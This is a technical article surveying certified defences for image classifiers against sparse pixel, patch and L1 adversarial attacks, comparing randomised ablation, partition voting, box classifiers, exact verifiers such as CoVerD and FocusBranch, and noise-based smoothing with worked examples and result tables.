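Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that ablation cannot certify a larger budget without more knowledge of the network. They divided the possible copies into those that only the original image can produce, those that only the attacked image can produce, and those that both can. The original image produces a copy in the first group with probability Δ, and the attacked image produces one in the second group with the same probability. A network could answer with the correct label on every copy in the first group and with the strongest rival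 on every copy in the second. The attack would then lower the correct label's probability and raise the rival's by exactly Δ each, as the runner-up condition assumes.

They did find a small improvement, which was to round the lower bound up and the upper bounds down to the next multiple of 1/C(d, k). This works because every label's probability is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k). But C(d, k) is so large that the rounding made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

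Jia and colleagues improved the certificates by bounding the probabilities of all the labels together, instead of assuming that one rival might have received every vote the winner didn't. At five changed pixels, this raised certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a certificate, from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. For the same number of changed pixels, random replacement certified no CIFAR-10 images and 7.0% of ImageNet images.

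Their larger contribution covers classifiers that return several labels, as a search engine might. To push the correct label out of the top n, an attacker has to lift n rivals above it, and all of them must share the votes that the attack can move. The condition is

p − Δ > the smallest value of (Sₜ + Δ) / t, for t from 1 to n

Here Sₜ is the sum of the upper bounds for the t weakest of the n strongest rivals. The weakest of t rivals cannot have more than their average, so t appears in the denominator.

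Suppose the correct label has 40% of the votes and its strongest rivals have 30%, 15% and 10%. The label is certain to stay in first place if 2Δ < 0.10, so Δ must be below 0.05. For the top three, t = 2 gives the loosest limit. The condition is then 0.40 − Δ > (0.25 + Δ)/2, which allows a Δ of up to 0.183. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the label is therefore certified to stay first after any change to one pixel, and to stay in the top three after any change to four. In ImageNet tests, 69.2% of images were certified to keep the correct label in the top three after any change to five pixels.

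### Fixed groups of pixels instead of random ones

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, removed the randomness. They divide the pixels into T groups that do not overlap, train a separate small network on each group, and let the networks vote. A changed pixel belongs to one group, so it can alter only one vote. Each altered vote can reduce the winner's lead by at most two, which gives the certificate

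certified pixels = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one smaller. When 60 networks divide an MNIST image between them, each receives 13 or 14 pixels. A vote of 40 to 15 has a lead of 25, which certifies that changing any 12 pixels cannot change the prediction. This certificate requires no sampling and has no chance of error.

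Two refinements make these certificates larger. The first gives each network pixels spread evenly across the image, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points compared with random groups. The second adds a run-off in which every network chooses between the top two labels by comparing its scores for them, so networks that first voted for a third label can also add to the winner's lead. The certificate then has to show that the attacker can neither reverse the run-off nor keep the winner from reaching it.

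The table compares the methods at the settings with the best medians.

| Method | MNIST median | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, Levine and Feizi | 8 | 96.7% | 7 | 78.3% |
| Ablation, Jia and colleagues' certificate | 10 | 93.1% | 10 | 64.7% |
| Partition voting with a run-off | 12 | 87.2% | 13 | 62.4% |

Partition voting is also more accurate than randomised ablation at the same median certificate. With a median certificate of 10 pixels, its accuracy was 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 96.1% on MNIST. One likely reason is that each network always receives the same pixel positions and can specialise in them, whereas randomised ablation needs one network that works with any selection of pixels.

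Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation with 100,000 copies. Training was about ten times slower at these settings, though the networks can train in parallel. The certificate also holds if the attacker has altered the same pixels in every training image, because each pixel is an input to only one network. This protection matters less for photographs than for data from many sensors, where an attacker might control one sensor from the start.

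These guarantees are modest compared with the budgets that attackers use in tests. On CIFAR-10, ablation with k = 50 cannot certify any image against 20 changed pixels, because the most it can certify is 13. Partition voting with 180 networks certified 41.6% of images against any 24 changed pixels. The sTRADES network did better at 20 pixels (61.7%) and on clean images, but the 61.7% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

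### Certificates from boxes

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, replaced voting with a classifier called Box-NN, which stores labelled boxes. Each box gives an allowed range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and Box-NN assigns the image the label of the nearest box.

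Changing one pixel changes the distance to each box by at most one. If the nearest box is 10 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 37 away, the gap is 27. Each change can shrink the gap by at most two, so the prediction is safe against 13 changes. Computing the certificate takes one pass over the boxes.

The median certificate was 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than for partition voting. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, it was 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's ablation. But the other methods certified more images at small budgets. Pal and colleagues also found the boxes hard to learn on more complex data, and reported no results on colour photographs.

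A theorem motivates the design of Box-NN. If a classifier resists changes to r pixels on all but a small share of images, then for at least one label, nearly all of the images lie in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−r²/n), where n is the number of pixels. For 13 changes on MNIST, that factor is about 0.81. The bound is therefore weak at realistic budgets, and the case for Box-NN depends on its measured certificates.

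### Why patches need a different ablation

An L0 certificate for 25 pixels protects against any 5×5 patch, but it also protects against every other arrangement of 25 pixels, which makes it needlessly hard to obtain. On CIFAR-10, ablation could keep at most 27 scattered pixels in each copy before more than half of the copies showed part of the patch.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, kept connected regions instead. Take an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch. Four scattered pixels include part of the patch with probability 0.463, while a 2×2 block, which also has four pixels, does so with probability 0.25. For an image h pixels high and w wide, with an m×m patch and a block or vertical strip of width s, the probabilities are

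block: Δ = (m + s − 1)² / (hw)

strip: Δ = (m + s − 1) / w

On CIFAR-10, a strip four pixels wide shows 128 pixels, nearly five times as many as the 27 scattered ones. A 5×5 patch touches only 8 of the 32 strips, so Δ is 0.25. The classifier can try all 32 strips instead of thousands of random copies, which makes the certificate exact. This raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4% in a validation test. Levine and Feizi also let the network abstain on strips with too little information, which helped greatly on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

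The final CIFAR-10 classifier had 83.8% clean accuracy and certified 57.6% of images against any 5×5 patch. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that scattered ablation certified 28.2% under the original certificate and 36.4% under the one from Jia and colleagues. On ImageNet, strips certified only 13.9% of images against a 42×42 patch.

The certified accuracy of the strip method depends on the patch's shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested every rectangle of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10, and the method's certified accuracy ranged from 0% to 72.7%. When each strip is four pixels wide, a horizontal line of 24 pixels touches 27 of the 32 strips, so it can change all but five of the votes. Partition voting certified 41.6% for every shape, and also for several separate patches with the same total area.

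Later patch defences hide only a small part of the image. PatchCleanser moves a mask over the image, so that at least one position covers the whole patch, and adds a second mask to settle disagreements. If the network gives the correct label for every pair of masks, no patch of that size can change the prediction. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet, for a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

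These results depend on a network that classifies masked images accurately. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinarily trained traffic-sign networks and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each certificate took 666 forward passes, the number that 36 masks would need if used singly and in pairs. The tests used digital patches. Each network was trained once, so the tests do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

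For larger images, current work mostly uses vision transformers, which can leave out the hidden parts. *MRCert* (2026) builds on one and reports comparisons on ImageNet with two leading approaches: PatchCURE, a masking defence, and CrossCert, which belongs to the line of smoothing defences that began with strips and blocks.

### Text and graphs

Ablation can also be applied to text, by removing words instead of pixels. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words in a sentence, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and takes a vote over the results. *AdaptDel* (2025) removes parts of the input at random and adapts the deletion rate to the input. For graphs, where an attacker adds or removes links, Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann published a certificate in 2020 based on randomly adding and deleting links at different rates. Most pairs of points in a real graph have no link, so using the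 same rate for both would create far more false links than there are real ones.

The same idea now gives certificates for language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied safety detectors, which decide whether a request is harmful. They smooth a detector by masking or randomly replacing tokens (the words and word pieces that the model reads), then compute the worst case much as Lee and colleagues did. The bound can be slightly tighter because a detector can answer only yes or no on each altered copy of the request.

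With random replacement, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certificate of 2.02 tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a region at the end of the request. The same study's attacks used 20-token suffixes, about three times the length the larger certificate covers. A much larger certificate may not be desirable, because 20 freely chosen tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the detector should then change its answer.

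## Exact L0 verification and L1 certificates

Randomised ablation and partition voting certify a new classifier that takes a vote. A verifier instead works on an ordinary network, using its weights to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer for a particular image. The developer doesn't need to retrain the network, a prediction still takes one forward pass, and the proof has no sampling error. However, exact L0 verification has so far been limited to small networks because it takes too long on larger ones.

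An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 16 billion ways to choose four of them, 2.4 trillion to choose five and 320 trillion to choose six. The attacker can give the chosen pixels any shades. GPUPoly, a program that checks all shades of a set of pixels at once, took about 16 milliseconds for a set of 34 pixels in one published run. At that speed, checking every set of five pixels separately would take about 1,200 years on one graphics processor (GPU).

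### Bounding a network with straight lines

GPUPoly uses linear bound propagation, which replaces the non-linear steps of a network with straight lines above and below them. The most common such step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the program knows that a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 3, it can use

z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

With lines like these in place of every ReLU, the program works back from the margin to the pixels. For each rival label, this gives a linear function that is never above the true margin on any allowed image y:

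margin(y) ≥ w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + b

If the smallest value of the right-hand side is positive for every rival, the network is robust on that image. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because the true margin may be well above the lines.

As with a linear classifier, the worst attack within a budget of t pixels changes the t pixels that can lower the value most, so finding the smallest value over an L0 ball does not require trying every set of pixels. Here is an example with five grey pixels, b = 1.4 and a budget of two pixels.

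| Pixel | Value | Weight | Most harmful change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | to 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 | to 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | to 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3 | to 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | −1 | to 1 | 0.3 |

The function equals 2.9 on the original image. The two largest drops add up to 2.7, which leaves 0.2, so the network is robust to any change of two pixels. A program that allowed all five pixels to change would subtract 4.5 and fail to prove robustness. For a colour image, the program first adds up the drops of each pixel's three channels.

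This bound is exact for the linear function, but the lines can be too loose to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, allowing the attacker to change one pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the bound proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that an exact method had found robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks, which apply small filters across the image, it did so for between 0 and 57 of the 93 to 95 robust images. It proved robustness for none of the images on two Fashion-MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. A verifier therefore has to split the problem into smaller parts, where the lines are tighter.

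### Covering many sets of pixels at once

If a network is robust when 34 particular pixels can all change freely, it is also robust to changes in any five of those 34. One check can therefore verify many sets of five. To verify every set of five pixels in the image, the verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of five lies inside at least one block.

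A small example is the Fano plane. With its seven points labelled A to G, only seven blocks cover all 21 pairs:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG, ACG

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, applies this idea to images. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how it works:

1. Test 400 random sets of each size up to 99 pixels, and use the success rates and times to choose the block sizes.
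2. Take a covering of the whole image and check each block with GPUPoly.
3. If a block fails, cover it with smaller blocks and check those.
4. If a block of exactly t pixels fails, pass it to an exact solver, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

The exact solver treats each uncertain ReLU as a yes-or-no choice in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). It has no approximation error, but it is much slower than GPUPoly.

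Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when the attacker could change five pixels. One reason was that its coverings were far too large, with about four times as many blocks as the best-known general lower bound for four pixels and more than eight times as many for five. Finite geometry provides much smaller coverings, but like the Fano plane, they exist only for certain numbers of points and block sizes, which don't match the usual image sizes.

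Shapira, Wiesel and their colleagues solved this in CoVerD by taking a geometric covering for more points than the image has pixels and deleting the surplus points from every block. For example, deleting points A, B and D from the Fano plane leaves an empty block and the blocks CE, CF, CG, EF, EG and FG, which cover all six pairs of the other four points. The resulting blocks can differ in size, but a verifier can handle blocks of different sizes. CoVerD predicts the sizes from a formula, so it can compare many coverings without building them.

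In one run on an MNIST image where up to four pixels could change, CoVerD selected a collection of 292,561 blocks averaging 34 pixels over one of 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels, because GPUPoly succeeded on about 94% of sets of 34 pixels but only 66% of sets of 41, and every failure adds more blocks to check. The run took about 23 minutes on eight GPUs and never used the exact solver. Shapira and colleagues found that CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at proving robustness to four-pixel changes, and 5.1 times as fast for five pixels.

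Both programs still let every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. In 2025, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this box bound with the sum of the t largest drops within the block. More blocks passed, so the verifier could start with larger ones. On CoVerD's hardest tests, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

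### FocusBranch

In a covering design, all the changed pixels must lie inside the same block. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) loosened this requirement. Its verifier divides the problem into nodes, each with a focus set of pixels and a level l. If an attacker can change at most t pixels, a node includes every attack that changes at most t − l pixels outside the focus set. At level 0 it includes every attack within the budget, and at level t all the changed pixels must lie in the focus set, as in CoVerD.

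For example, suppose the budget is four pixels and a node has the focus set {1,3,7,8} and level 2. The node includes an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only two of them lie outside the set, but not an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because three of them do.

The worst case for a linear function is still easy to compute. The program takes the l largest drops in the focus set, then the t − l largest drops among all remaining pixels. In the five-pixel example above, a node with the focus set {3,4,5} and level 1 has a worst case of 0.9 + 1.5 = 2.4, compared with 2.7 for the full L0 ball.

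If the bound fails on a node, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- **The focus set has more than l pixels.** The program covers the set with smaller ones and keeps the level the same. It can split {1,3,7,8} at level 2 into {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which together contain every pair.
- **The focus set has exactly l pixels.** The program adds one more pixel and raises the level by one, creating a new node for each pixel it could add. In an image of eight pixels, {1,3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3.

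The second kind of split can save a lot of work. On MNIST with a budget of five pixels, proving a level-1 node, which has a single focus pixel, covers all 15.5 billion sets of five that contain that pixel. If the program proves all 784 such nodes, it has covered all 2.4 trillion sets. If it proves only some of them, it can skip every later node whose focus set contains a pixel from a proved node.

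Starting at a low level wastes time if nearly all the nodes fail, so FocusBranch first samples nodes of different sizes and levels to estimate how often they pass and how long they take. It then chooses the starting level and block sizes with the shortest predicted time. The exact solver is a last resort for nodes that fail at level t with only t focus pixels, and was needed for just 7.4% of the images that FocusBranch proved robust.

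### What FocusBranch can prove

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, usually with 100 images each and a limit of 30 minutes per image on four GPUs. They left out images that the network misclassified or that had a known adversarial example within the budget. The table gives the share of the remaining images that each verifier proved robust to any change of five pixels.

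| Verifier | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| CoVerD | 0.2% | 31.0% |
| CoVerD with the tighter 2025 bounds | 42.5% | 61.4% |
| FocusBranch | 87.2% | 85.9% |

FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds to prove an image robust on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Across all the networks tested at each budget, it proved 99.8% of the remaining images robust for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 56.8% for six.

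FocusBranch's gain has different causes on fully connected and convolutional networks. When Deng and colleagues turned off all parallel processing and used one GPU, mostly with budgets of five and six pixels, FocusBranch still verified 292 images on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the best competing verifier. On convolutional networks it verified 140, compared with 155 for the best competitor, so its advantage there comes mainly from checking many nodes in one batch. The linear bounds of a convolutional network often depend on only a few pixels, so allowing even one changed pixel outside the focus set can spoil the bound. FocusBranch therefore almost always starts these networks at level t, where it works much like CoVerD.

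The percentages above leave out images on which the network had already failed, so they are not certified accuracies. The next table includes all 100 test images for four of the networks, with a budget of five pixels.

| Network | Correct without attack | No known adversarial example | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 68 | 47 |
| Same network after L0 training | 100 | 70 | 61 |
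| MNIST, convolutional | 94 | 67 | 67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 86 | 54 | 32 |

The last two columns are an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the convolutional MNIST network the bounds are equal, so its robust accuracy on these images is exactly 67%. L0 training raised the fully connected network's lower bound by 14 points but its upper bound by only two, which suggests that the training did more to make the network easier to verify than to make it robust. Five of the six fully connected networks in the experiments had L0 training. On the sixth, in the first row, FocusBranch proved 69.1% of the remaining images robust at five pixels.

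Network size severely limits exact L0 verification. Deng and colleagues tested their largest network, which had 34,688 neurons, on ten images, with a budget of three pixels and a time limit of one hour per image. FocusBranch proved robustness for eight of the nine images that the network classified correctly, taking 13 minutes on average. On CIFAR-10, where three pixels have nine colour values, it proved robustness for four of the five correctly classified images, again from a sample of ten. Randomised ablation had a median certificate of 16 pixels on ImageNet, though only for a classifier that votes.

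### L1 certificates from Laplace noise

Linear bound propagation can also certify small networks against L1 attacks. For larger networks, the usual method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote, much as randomised ablation does by hiding pixels. In 2019, Teng and colleagues used Laplace noise for L1 certificates. With this noise, the probability density of producing a noisy copy z from an image x is proportional to

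exp(−‖z − x‖₁ / b)

where b sets the strength of the noise. If an attacker changes x by a perturbation of L1 size r, the distance from any copy z to the image changes by at most r. The density at z therefore rises by a factor of at most e^(r/b), and so does the probability of any outcome of the vote.

Suppose the winning label has a probability of p on the noisy copies. All the other labels together have 1 − p, and after the attack they have at most e^(r/b) · (1 − p). The winner keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, so the certificate is

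r < b · ln(1 / (2(1 − p)))

If b = 1 and the winner has 90% of the votes, the certified L1 size is ln 5, or about 1.6. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same bound from a more general optimisation problem.

### Uniform noise

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), Yang, Duan and colleagues studied which noise suits which norm. They got better L1 results by adding uniform noise between −λ and λ to each value, using a certificate that Lee and colleagues had published in 2019 without experiments.

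The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attack shifts the cube, and the vote can change only because of copies in the part where the old and new cubes don't overlap. Moving one value by |δᵢ| takes away a share |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the overlap, so for the whole perturbation the lost share is at most

Δ = ‖δ‖₁ / (2λ)

The majority condition from randomised ablation, p − Δ > 1/2, then gives a certified L1 size of 2λ(p − 1/2).

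The table compares the certified L1 size for the two kinds of noise when both have a standard deviation of 1, which means b = 0.71 and λ = 1.73.

| Winner's share of the votes | Laplace noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 2.77 | 1.70 |

Uniform noise is better unless the vote is nearly unanimous. Uniform noise cannot certify more than λ, whereas the Laplace certificate keeps growing as p approaches 1. The comparison assumes the network does equally well under both kinds of noise, which may not be true in practice.

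Yang and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They also proved a limit on what smoothing can certify from the label probabilities alone. Under L-infinity, the largest useful certificate shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows, but under L1 it does not.

### A deterministic version

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness*, removed the sampling. Their method doesn't add noise. For each colour value, it draws a threshold s between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5, and keeps only whether the value is above the threshold:

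- If s is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the value with the midpoint of its part. With s = 0.4, values up to 0.4 become 0.2 and higher values become 0.7.
- If s is 1 or more, the value becomes 0.5 whatever it was.

An attack that moves a value from 0.50 to 0.60 affects the copy only if the threshold falls between those two numbers, which happens with probability 0.1/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all values gives at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), the same Δ as for uniform noise.

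This sum is a valid bound even if the thresholds depend on each other. A single random number can therefore set all of them, for example by adding a fixed offset for each colour value and wrapping round at 2λ. In an 8-bit image, every colour value is a multiple of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of the random number matter, and the classifier can try them all and count the votes exactly. With λ = 4, this takes 2,040 forward passes instead of 100,000.

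Exact counts also allow larger certificates. With sampling, Yang and colleagues bounded only the winner's share, so they could certify nothing when it was below half. The deterministic method knows every label's share and can certify an L1 size of

λ × (winner's share − runner-up's share)

If λ = 4 and the top two labels have 45% and 15% of the votes, the certificate is 1.2. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger certificates than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, partly because the underlying network classifies these copies more accurately than copies with added noise.

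Even so, a certificate for the usual L1 attack budget of 12 on CIFAR-10 would be hard to obtain. It requires λ to be above 12, so each copy would hold information about fewer than 128 of the 3,072 colour values on average. The other values would all be 0.5, which would make the method closely resemble randomised ablation.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the thousands of forward passes by using a formula to estimate how noise would affect the network's scores, mainly for L2 certificates. (The name refers to Laplace's approximation, not to Laplace noise.) They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and better certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing. However, the formula treats most of the network as linear near the image, and the stated confidence level covers only random samples drawn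 from the resulting approximation. Without a bound on the approximation error, the method's certificates are weaker evidence than those based on counting the network's actual predictions on noisy copies of the image.

### Choosing a certificate

The best choice depends mainly on whether the developer can retrain the network and deploy a classifier that votes.

| Classifier and data | Attacker | Certificate | Computation per image |
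|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with a few thousand neurons, small greyscale images | Up to five or six pixels | FocusBranch | Seconds to 30 minutes on four GPUs |
| Voting classifier, images of CIFAR-10 size | Scattered pixels | Partition voting | Milliseconds, after longer training |
| Voting classifier, images of ImageNet size | Scattered pixels | Randomised ablation | About 10,000 forward passes |
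| Classifier that votes on strips or masked images | One patch | Strip voting or PatchCleanser | Tens to hundreds of forward passes |
| Voting classifier, 8-bit images | L1 | Deterministic thresholds | 510 × λ forward passes |
| Voting classifier, inputs without fixed steps | L1 | Uniform noise | About 100,000 forward passes |

There is no good way to certify a large network that the developer can't retrain, so an evaluator can usually report only the results of attacks. The smoothing theorems hold for any network, but Lin and colleagues show that under Gaussian noise, certified accuracy drops sharply if the network wasn't trained on noisy images.

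A certificate for one norm guarantees little about robustness under the other. An L0 certificate for five pixels does not rule out a successful attack that changes every pixel slightly. An L1 certificate covers some sparse changes, but a developer who cares only about sparse attacks will usually do better with an L0 method.

When a verifier runs out of time, the image's robustness is unknown, so the evaluator should report these images separately from those with a known adversarial example. Running attacks first, as Deng and colleagues did, is quicker because FocusBranch is slow at finding adversarial examples.

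The evaluator should also attack the images a verifier has passed, since the software can have bugs even when the theorem behind it is correct. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely available verification library, reported some images as robust to L0 attacks even though those images had known adversarial examples within the budget. The library's L0 code assumed that every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of the networks used inputs on a different scale.
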